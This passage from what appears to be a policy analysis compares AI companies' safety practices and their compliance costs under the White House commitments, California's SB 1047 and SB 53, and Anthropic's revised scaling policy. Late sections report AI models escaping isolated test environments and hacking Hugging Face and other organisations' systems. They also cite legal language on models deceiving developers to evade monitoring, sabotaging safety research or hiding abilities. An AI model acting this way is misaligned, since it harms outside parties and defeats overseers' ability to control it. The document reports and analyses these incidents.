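The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Apple, the last to sign, 13%. The top six companies were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

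The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better. The gap fits Dickinson's argument about standards that mirror large companies' own habits, but it would also fit if large companies publish more about everything they do. Inflection scored only 37% despite being in the first group.

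Still, the lawyers' view that the companies were already doing these things looks too generous. Seventeen months after the first signatures, even the first seven companies had no adequate public evidence for nearly a third of what they had promised. An earlier check by MIT Technology Review, described by Wang and colleagues, also found gaps. The magazine asked the seven companies about their progress after a year and got replies from six. It found evidence of work on testing and watermarking, but less on sharing information, rewarding outside reports and publishing their own reports.

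### Who would have paid

The table shows the average score on each commitment for all sixteen companies, the Forum's six members, and the other ten. The last two columns are calculated from the individual scores in Wang and colleagues.

| Commitment | All 16 companies | Six Forum members | Other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangers | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| Sharing information | 53% | 83% | 35% |
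| Protecting model weights | 17% | 44% | 0% |
| Rewarding outside reports | 34% | 75% | 10% |
| Labelling audio and images | 92% | 100% | 88% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 81% | 54% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% | 43% |
| Helping with society's problems | 35% | 50% | 27% |

The Forum's members are ahead on every commitment, so a law requiring all eight commitments would have cost the other companies more on average. The gap is widest on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, where eight companies, none of them members, scored zero. If a Forum member had asked Congress to require such rewards, the critics' description of a cost shift would have fitted well, although a reward programme is probably among the cheaper practices on the list.

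The averages hide large differences within a single commitment, most clearly in public reporting. All sixteen companies reported what their models or products could do, which is unsurprising because customers want to know. A law requiring this would have cost both leaders and laggards little, and would hardly have improved the weakest companies' practices. Only five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got credit for reporting safety evaluations, such as tests of whether a model helps with weapons. A duty to report those would have meant new work for the other eleven, including Microsoft. A broader reporting law would have required some additional reporting from OpenAI too, because the researchers found no full description of its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses.

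Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for the most demanding parts of testing and information-sharing. They showed that they had tested for every kind of risk the commitments list, from biological weapons to a model's ability to copy itself, and they shared non-public information with the government through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. A law requiring either practice would have added the least cost for these two and required new work from every other signatory. But those others included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which could afford the expense far more easily than a start-up could. A testing duty was therefore unlikely to push them out of the market or leave them short of money to compete.

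Protecting model weights would have cost some of the leaders money too. No developer met all three indicators:

- Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got credit for keeping weights in a secure environment.
- Google, Microsoft and OpenAI got credit for restricting access to employees who need it.
- Anthropic alone got credit for a programme to detect insider threats.

Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta, a Forum member. If the scores reflect the companies' practices, a law requiring all three measures would have made every developer on the list add at least one. It would therefore be hard to accuse a company that proposed such a law of asking only for what it already did.

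Meta's zero also raises the question of whether protecting weights burdens some companies more than others. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. The White House commitment concerns unreleased weights, so a law with the same wording would have required Meta to guard Llama's weights only until release. If legislators had instead required developers to protect weights permanently, Meta would have had to stop publishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which kept their flagship models' weights private, would have changed much less. The wording of the duty could therefore matter more to Meta than whether it already had good security.

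Nearly every company appears to have kept the labelling commitment, partly because many got full marks automatically for having flagship models that did not produce audio or images. Among the eight companies whose models did, the average score was 84%. Apple scored zero and Stability AI missed one of the four indicators. A labelling law would have imposed costs on those two but not on the companies without such models, at least until they started making them.

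A company can also do well on most practices and poorly on another. Anthropic, which ranked second overall, scored zero on the commitment to help with society's problems, while Salesforce and IBM each scored 67%. Congress was never likely to make that commitment compulsory, because a breach would be hard to define. But a company that does well on testing has an obvious reason to propose a law about testing.

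### What a score of zero can mean

Wang and colleagues measured what the companies disclose, but all of this assumes that the scores also reflect what the companies do. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, no company had promised to publish anything about how it was keeping its commitments. A zero may mean that the company does not follow the practice, that it follows it but has published nothing about it, or that it has published too little detail for the researchers to judge.

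The scoring notes on individual companies contain several doubtful cases. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero on testing because it did not show which risks they covered. Adobe described internal testing of its image model and lost the point for the same reason. Nvidia sells insider-threat detection to customers but does not state that it uses this detection to protect its own models.

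The difference affects a law's cost because a company that already follows a practice without disclosing it, and would have continued, faces a far smaller added cost than one that has never followed it, even though both could score zero. A law would therefore probably cost the apparent laggards less than the table suggests, though public documents don't show how much less.

The problem is worst for model weights, where describing a company's defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept that this is a good reason for silence, but they note that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so developers can evidently disclose something without giving away their defences.

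The scores can also be too high. Stability AI, Scale AI and Nvidia got credit for outside testing because they took part in a public red-teaming event, though a serious testing law would require much more. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though the researchers thought encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers chose to reward any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing.

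The choice of flagship model also affects the results. For Google, the researchers used Gemini 1.0, although Google had released newer models by the end of 2024.

A law on frontier developers would not have covered some of the laggards. Palantir mostly builds software platforms, and Scale AI's entry was Donovan, a tool for planning military and intelligence operations. Wang and colleagues were not entirely consistent in scoring Palantir. Their headline figures for weight security, an average of 17% with eleven companies at zero, include a zero for Palantir. In their detailed tables, it passes automatically because it is not a frontier developer, so the average is 23% and ten companies score zero. On testing, however, it got no automatic pass and scored zero. The researchers criticise the White House for giving the same commitments to companies with such different businesses.

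The study also leaves out companies that never signed. xAI and the French developer Mistral AI joined a separate set of international commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, but they are not among the sixteen. Both compete directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a law would have applied to any of their models that met its threshold. On the critics' theory, these are the rivals that matter most.

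Even perfect information about current practice would not be enough to determine *p*. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to keep each commitment, partly so that the public can tell whether the commitment changed what they did. At present it is impossible to tell how much of OpenAI's 83% reflects things it would have done without the commitments.

The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgements, or about a quarter, and the commitments' vague wording was a main reason. Companies promised, for instance, to "empower" their trust and safety teams, which handle abuse and harmful content. If Congress had copied such phrases into a law with fines attached, a company's lawyers and its regulator could easily have disagreed as often as the two scorers did. That would have increased legal exposure for high-scoring and low-scoring companies alike.

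### The 2023 executive order

In October 2023 President Joe Biden made part of this compulsory through an executive order, which the White House later described as building on the voluntary commitments. The order's text, available from GovInfo, the government's archive of official documents, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to do so. These are, roughly, general-purpose models powerful enough to threaten national security. Developers had to report:

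- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer.

Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report any very large computing clusters they had.

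The reporting duty covered much the same ground as the commitments on testing, weight security and sharing information with the government, but it cost less than a law requiring the practices themselves. For example, before the government's standards institute issued guidance on testing, a developer had to hand over the results of any tests it had run related to biological weapons, software attacks or self-replication. A developer that had run none had little to report, so one that tested extensively might even have had more paperwork. Developers sent these reports to the government and did not have to publish them, which avoided some of the difficulty with disclosing how they guard their weights.

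President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the duty lasted less than fifteen months. An executive order protects against backsliding less than a statute does, because the next president can revoke it without Congress. A company deciding in 2023 whether to build a permanent reporting team could not be sure how long it would need one.

Under their own terms, the voluntary commitments should have remained in effect after the order ended, because no similar federal regulation replaced it. But neither version of the text specifies whose regulations would end them. A company might argue that European rules, or a state law such as California's SB 53, have already ended them.

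### Since 2024

Wang and colleagues' scores stop at the end of 2024, so they cannot show whether the gap between leaders and laggards has narrowed since. Several more developers published safety frameworks in early 2025, which closed some of the gap on that practice. However, publishing a framework was not one of the 30 indicators, and some companies have since weakened theirs. A new round of scoring on the same indicators would be needed to find out whether companies such as Apple and Cohere now test more widely or protect their model weights better.

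The federal government has meanwhile returned to a voluntary approach. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that sets up a voluntary process for frontier developers to work with the government on the security of their models, according to Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*. CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access and Assessment* reports that, under the order, agencies will develop a test of models' cyber abilities and ask for up to 30 days' access to any qualifying model before its release.

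The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. It adds that participants may get closer help with security, but may also face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and test results. A developer that declines avoids these questions and any delay to its release, so under this arrangement the added burden falls on the companies that cooperate.

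## California's SB 53 and the stricter bill vetoed before it

California's legislature has passed two bills on catastrophic risks from frontier models, both by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 1047 would have required practices that even the leading developers had not adopted, while SB 53 mostly codified what they already did. If companies support safety laws because the compliance costs fall on their rivals, the leaders should have disliked the 2024 bill and been comfortable with the 2025 one.

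### What SB 1047 would have added

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and some expensive modifications of those models. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. Several of its duties went beyond what leading companies were then doing:

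- Shutdown. Before starting to train a model, a developer had to be able to halt the training and switch off every copy under its control. It also had to describe in detail when it would do so.
- Outside audits. From 2026, an independent auditor would check the developer's compliance every year, and the developer would publish a redacted version of the report.
- Liability. A developer had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
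- Signed statements. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a yearly statement of compliance for the Attorney General.
- Fast reporting. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also ask a court for damages or an injunction.

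Some of these duties would have cost more than others. A company that runs its model only on servers it controls can presumably already shut it down, so a shutdown duty would mostly have required planning and paperwork. The audits and the liability would have been a bigger change, because they would have let outsiders decide whether a company's precautions were good enough.

One clause of the vetoed bill fits the critics' argument particularly well. It would have let a court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care consider whether its safety protocol was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. Leading companies' voluntary practices would have become part of the standard for judging those behind them, so a leader that improved its own protocol would have increased its rivals' legal risk.

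### Where the companies stood in 2024

| Company | Had it published a safety framework by August 2024? | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Asked for amendments, then gave cautious support |
| OpenAI | Yes | Opposed |
| Google | Yes | Opposed |
| Meta | No | Opposed |
| xAI | No | Its owner, Elon Musk, gave support |

A crude version of the critics' argument implies that companies with a framework will support a safety law and companies without one will oppose it. This holds for Meta and roughly for Anthropic, but not for OpenAI, Google or xAI.

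The added-cost formula better explains companies' positions on SB 1047. The bill would have been expensive for every developer, including the leaders, so a company guided by cost would be expected to oppose it or try to cut it back to what the company was already doing. OpenAI and Google opposed it. Google had a further reason, because the bill would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check the identity and purposes of certain customers. OpenAI argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier safety. A company could make that argument whether it wanted a federal law or no law at all, so it is weak evidence of OpenAI's motive.

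Meta would have had higher costs than developers that keep their weights private, because the duty of care also covered many modified versions of a model and the developer's testing had to consider what outsiders might do to it. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to switch off copies of Llama that others had downloaded. The extra cost would have continued even after Meta had matched the leading developers on everything else, which makes it a better ground for complaint than not having a framework yet.

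Anthropic's conduct only partly fits the cost argument. In July 2024 it asked legislators to narrow the bill, as a cost-conscious leader would. After they made many of the changes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that he was not certain, but that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The amended bill still contained audit and liability provisions that would have cost Anthropic money. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, it complained of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", so it seems never to have supported the earlier bill strongly.

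Elon Musk's support for SB 1047, the vetoed bill, is the hardest for the critics to explain in terms of cost. He posted on X in August 2024 that California should probably pass it, but his company xAI did not publish a safety framework until the following February. xAI therefore had more to build than OpenAI or Google, and by the critics' cost argument it should have opposed the bill.

Musk may have meant what he wrote, since he had called for AI regulation for many years. He may also have hoped that the bill would slow OpenAI, which he was suing at the time. In Salop and Scheffman's model, a firm can profit even from a rule that raises its own costs, but nothing in SB 1047 would obviously have made compliance cheaper for xAI than for OpenAI. Or he may have given the matter little thought, because a post on X committed him to nothing and Newsom might veto the bill anyway. Five companies are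 too few to settle whether cost alone decides a company's position, but the support of a laggard's owner is some evidence against it.

### The veto and the second bill

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopaedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. A law that met the first objection would have put costs on smaller developers. He did not object that the bill favoured established companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive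 Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections.

Newsom then appointed a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their June 2025 report compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which hid their knowledge that smoking causes cancer. It recommended that developers disclose what they know about their models' risks. Anthropic has since announced that Cuéllar will join it as chief global affairs officer. Critics may see this as a sign of regulatory capture, although the group also recommended outside assessments, which would have cost Anthropic money and did not become compulsory.

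SB 53 implemented much of the report. It was narrower than SB 1047, and legislators narrowed it again to satisfy opponents. By the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's account, the amendments:

- removed yearly independent audits, which would have begun in 2030;
- raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million;
- reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
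- let developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, instead of publishing their assessments;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

The higher revenue threshold exempted mid-sized developers from the main duties, which is the opposite of what a company trying to burden its smaller competitors would want. Most of the other changes saved money for both the leaders and the laggards. Audits in particular would have been a new expense for everyone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had explained in an earlier analysis that the audits would not start until 2030 because the AI auditing industry was too small.

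Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after the final amendments, dated 5 September 2025, so it backed a version without audits. Critics would expect this of a company that supports laws only up to the level of its own practice. But the timing does not show that Anthropic wanted the audits removed, and it may have been waiting for a nearly final text. Wiener told a conference in February 2026 that audits might return under California's next governor, Broadband Breakfast reported. Audit requirements have since appeared in other legislation.

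### What SB 53 requires

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two categories of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Most of the costly duties apply only to large frontier developers.

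| Duty of a large frontier developer | Who already did it before the law? |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind; Meta and xAI from February 2025 |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a rule; Meta to some extent; xAI late for Grok 4 |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | None of the five |
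| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | None of the five |
| Let staff report dangers anonymously, and protect them if they do | Anthropic and OpenAI in part; little is public about the others |
| Pay a penalty for breaking its own framework | None of the five |

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including how it decides that a model could be dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased weights and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. The legislature acknowledged in the law that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but found that not all of them reported consistently enough.

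The law sets no standard for a framework's content, as the Assembly committee stressed. A company must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk, and then do what it has written. Companies with weaker safety practices can therefore comply at little cost. For example, Meta scored zero on protecting model weights in Wang and colleagues' study. SB 53 requires it to describe its approach to securing unreleased weights, but not to adopt the measures that Anthropic or OpenAI use.

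The report that accompanies a new model must summarise the risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps the developer took under its framework. An ordinary system card counts if it contains this information. Anthropic said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar practices, and Wang and colleagues had credited Meta with reporting some safety evaluations by the end of 2024.

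The law requires a developer to publish the report before or when it releases the model, which is stricter than common practice was. In 2025, Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks after making the model available, and xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August. Both companies had the information, so the law would mainly have made them rush some work or delay the launch. Because developers race to release models, a delay of a few weeks could easily cost more than writing the report.

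### What was new even for the leaders

Before SB 53, California had no office to receive incident reports from AI developers. Now a developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of critical incident:

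1. someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
2. a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
4. a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

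A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Most developers will therefore rarely have anything to report, but they still need people who can recognise an incident and investigate it in time. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained, in a joint letter printed by the Assembly committee, that a company might not know all the facts after 15 days. The final law allows a company to amend its report later.

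Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The trade groups called quarterly reports unnecessary and worried that hackers or foreign governments could steal them. A leading company would mostly be summarising existing work, but one that has never considered the risks of internal use would first have to assess them, because its framework must cover the subject.

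The whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A large developer must give them an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, update them every month on the investigation and show the reports to its directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed it anyway. California already protected workers who reported breaches of the law. SB 53 also protects covered employees who report a serious danger when the company has broken no law. The trade groups saw no need for special rules for one industry.

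A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that could face the full set of duties, would pay at most 0.2% of that revenue per violation. Smaller frontier developers have some duties, but the law's civil penalty does not apply to them.

The main new cost for the leaders is the risk of being fined for breaking their own promises. A company with a long, specific framework has more promises it could break than one with a few vague pages, so leaders may have a higher *a*, the cost of paperwork and legal exposure, than laggards do. They also have an incentive to write less, which would leave the public with poorer information than the voluntary system provided.

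### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Anthropic wrote in its endorsement that SB 53's requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It argued that without the law, competition could push developers to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" as their models became more powerful. Anthropic had the same worry when it later warned about commitments being quietly abandoned.

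Anthropic also asked for the law to go further. It worried that a threshold based on computing power could miss some powerful models. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology changed.

These requests would have affected Anthropic's costs differently. Anthropic said that it already documented its tests in detail, so a duty to do so would probably have cost it less than it cost companies that publish less. A better threshold would mainly have extended the law to other developers, which would also have suited Anthropic. But a regulator with the power to rewrite the rules could have imposed duties that Anthropic did not expect or like, so a company that was only trying to turn its current habits into law would have had little reason to want one. An earlier version of the bill gave the Attorney General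 a limited form of this power, to adjust which developers the bill covered, but legislators replaced it with yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology. None of the three requests would have restored the audits.

In August 2025, OpenAI instead sent Newsom a letter about state AI rules in general, and its post on the letter did not mention SB 53. OpenAI (2025) proposed that California treat a frontier developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed a parallel framework such as the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI had already done both, so it would have faced almost no added cost in California, while a developer that had done neither would have had to follow the state's rules.

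Other developers could have signed the same agreements, so the proposal was less clearly a cost shift than it appears. It also aimed to avoid duplication, since reporting the same tests to three governments does not triple the safety benefit. But a voluntary agreement with a federal agency might demand less than the state law, or end.

SB 53 contains a narrower version of the idea. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident-reporting rules if the federal standard is at least as strict. A developer that chooses this route but fails to meet the federal standard violates SB 53.

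### Which rivals are left to pay

About two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture and said it was largely to blame for a wave of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

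For SB 53, the exemption is strong evidence against the charge. A start-up that builds products on another company's model has no duties under the law unless it also trains a frontier model itself. One that trains a frontier model but has less than $500 million in revenue must publish basic facts with each release, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. It must also report critical incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules, but it does not need a safety framework. Even a start-up with billions of dollars from investors is exempt from the heavier duties until its revenue passes the threshold. The law also calls for a plan for a public computing cluster, which could eventually make research cheaper for outsiders if the legislature funds it.

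The trade groups' objection was nearly the reverse of Sacks's. They complained that the main duties left out small developers, who might build a dangerous model, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. OpenAI argued in its letter that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if their American competitors had to obey them. If these objections are right, SB 53 puts the leading companies at a disadvantage to some of their competitors.

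Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also states that no current model reaches the law's computing threshold, which is hard to reconcile with its own list or with Anthropic and OpenAI treating the law as binding on them. xAI probably belongs on the list too, because the law counts affiliates' revenue and xAI merged with the social network X in 2025.

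Of these companies, Meta and xAI have the most catching up to do, and both can pay for it. Both had also published frameworks before legislators finalized the bill's text, so SB 53 did not cause part of their cost. They may still dislike the law, but it is very unlikely to force them out of the market or stop them from building better models. It also would not raise their prices much, because most of the duties impose fixed costs.

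Sacks's charge is stronger if it concerns state regulation as a whole. In its letter, OpenAI referred to about 1,000 AI bills moving through state legislatures in 2025, and a start-up might struggle to keep track of even a few different state laws. But Anthropic can hardly be responsible for most of those bills, and it had also said it preferred a federal standard to a patchwork of state rules.

The exemption could shrink, too. The legislature wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of the companies covered. The $500 million threshold is not adjusted for inflation, whereas the dollar thresholds in SB 1047 would have been. A start-up could reasonably worry about future changes to the law, even if the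 current version costs it almost nothing.

### No sound estimate of the cost

Neither the state nor academic researchers appear to have published a sound estimate of what SB 53 costs developers. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) estimated only the public's costs, based on the July version of the bill, which still required audits. The Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. These figures are out of date because the final law made another agency responsible for handling incident reports.

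AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* describes California's assessment of its rules on automated decision-making, which assumed 240 to 360 hours of programming at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year. These figures shouldn't be used to estimate the cost of SB 53, because they are for ordinary businesses changing their software, while a frontier developer needs specialists who can test whether a model might help someone build a biological weapon.

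A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that complying takes 20 specialists who cost $500,000 a year each, or $10 million in total. That is 2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, but 0.05% for one with $20 billion. A developer that has just outgrown the exemption and has no safety team would have the most reason to complain, if such a company exists. Most of the companies that Brookings names are far larger.

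That company could still keep its added cost small by writing a modest framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, summarised the law as requiring companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. If a laggard can comply with little effort, the law neither shifts much cost to it nor makes it much safer, which weakens both sides' claims.

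### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Johnston made that remark while accusing OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in early February 2026, and chief executive Sam Altman said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required special safeguards for models in that category, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

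OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model with high cyber abilities could also work on its own for long periods, a reading it had explained in the system card. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect measures. The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already had the world's best results on tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous.

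The dispute is over what OpenAI's framework meant before the release. SB 53 excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. An honest belief in its own reading would therefore help OpenAI against a charge of misleading the public, but not necessarily against a charge of breaking its framework. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, so the complaint remained an allegation.

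The case does show that SB 53 can put a leader at a disadvantage. OpenAI had the highest score in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, and it faced the accusation because it had written a specific promise. A company with a vaguer framework could have released the same model without giving the Midas Project anything to quote. But OpenAI could easily have avoided the problem by clarifying its framework before the release, since the law lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

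### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated testing environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a serious failure of control, but SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident may not cover it. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the public accounts do not suggest $1 billion of damage. The attack would therefore count only if the models had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It would probably have fit more easily under SB 1047's broader definition, which included a model acting on its own without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

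The following month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called this a surprising reversal, given the company's opposition to state legislation in 2024. OpenAI now described the law as an important foundation. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another company's security, and to strengthen their defences against models that try to get around internal controls.

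By then OpenAI had promised to do much of this voluntarily. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that after the attack OpenAI pledged more isolated testing environments, stronger controls on its AI agents and more spending on the ability to intervene. A law requiring the same measures would have cost OpenAI little extra, while any developer without such safeguards would have had to build them. The critics' argument therefore applies to this proposal about as well as to Anthropic's endorsement a year earlier. But OpenAI had a strong reason to adopt the measures, and so did its competitors. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of test environments and entered three outside organisations' systems.

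Newsom has moved partway back towards the bill he vetoed. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that he signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents. SB 1047 would have required developers, before training their models, to be able to shut them down.

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company failed to secure and monitor its tests, missed signs that its agents were escaping, and had assured the public that it kept the tests under strict control. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Bonta reportedly sued for public nuisance and for breaches of the state's Unfair Competition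 Law, a general ban on unfair and fraudulent business practices.

Those claims do not depend on a special law for frontier developers. A company whose public safety promises turned out to be misleading already risked a lawsuit, so part of the legal exposure that SB 53 seems to create existed before the law. Estimates of the law's added cost should exclude that part, for OpenAI and for any other developer that advertises its precautions.

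## Safety pledges that companies weakened or withdrew

A law that requires a safety practice costs a leading AI company almost nothing only if the company would have kept the practice anyway. On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew the best-known commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise to stop training or releasing models that it could not make safe enough. It kept other parts of the policy, and comparing what it kept with what it dropped helps to show which laws would cost a leading company money.

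### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

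Version 2.2, published as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was more detailed. For example, a model that could significantly help people with a basic science degree to make and use biological or nuclear weapons needed ASL-3 safeguards. These protect against misuse of the model and against theft of its weights by criminals and other attackers who do not work for a state. If Anthropic could not introduce the safeguards at once, it would:

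- use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or moving its weights to an isolated network;
- if those were not possible, replace the model with a weaker one, or delete its weights if the problem was security;
- pause the training of any equally capable model until the ASL-3 security measures were ready.

Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model or delete weights. A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 version had reserved this exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe,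 according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic broadened it in October 2024.

The promise was therefore weaker than many people believed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but was responsible for the impression that it could not. A reader commented on the LessWrong forum's copy of the piece that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Others had never believed that it was. In an earlier LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a contributor wrote that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice.

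### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company moved several earlier commitments into the recommendations or removed them.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
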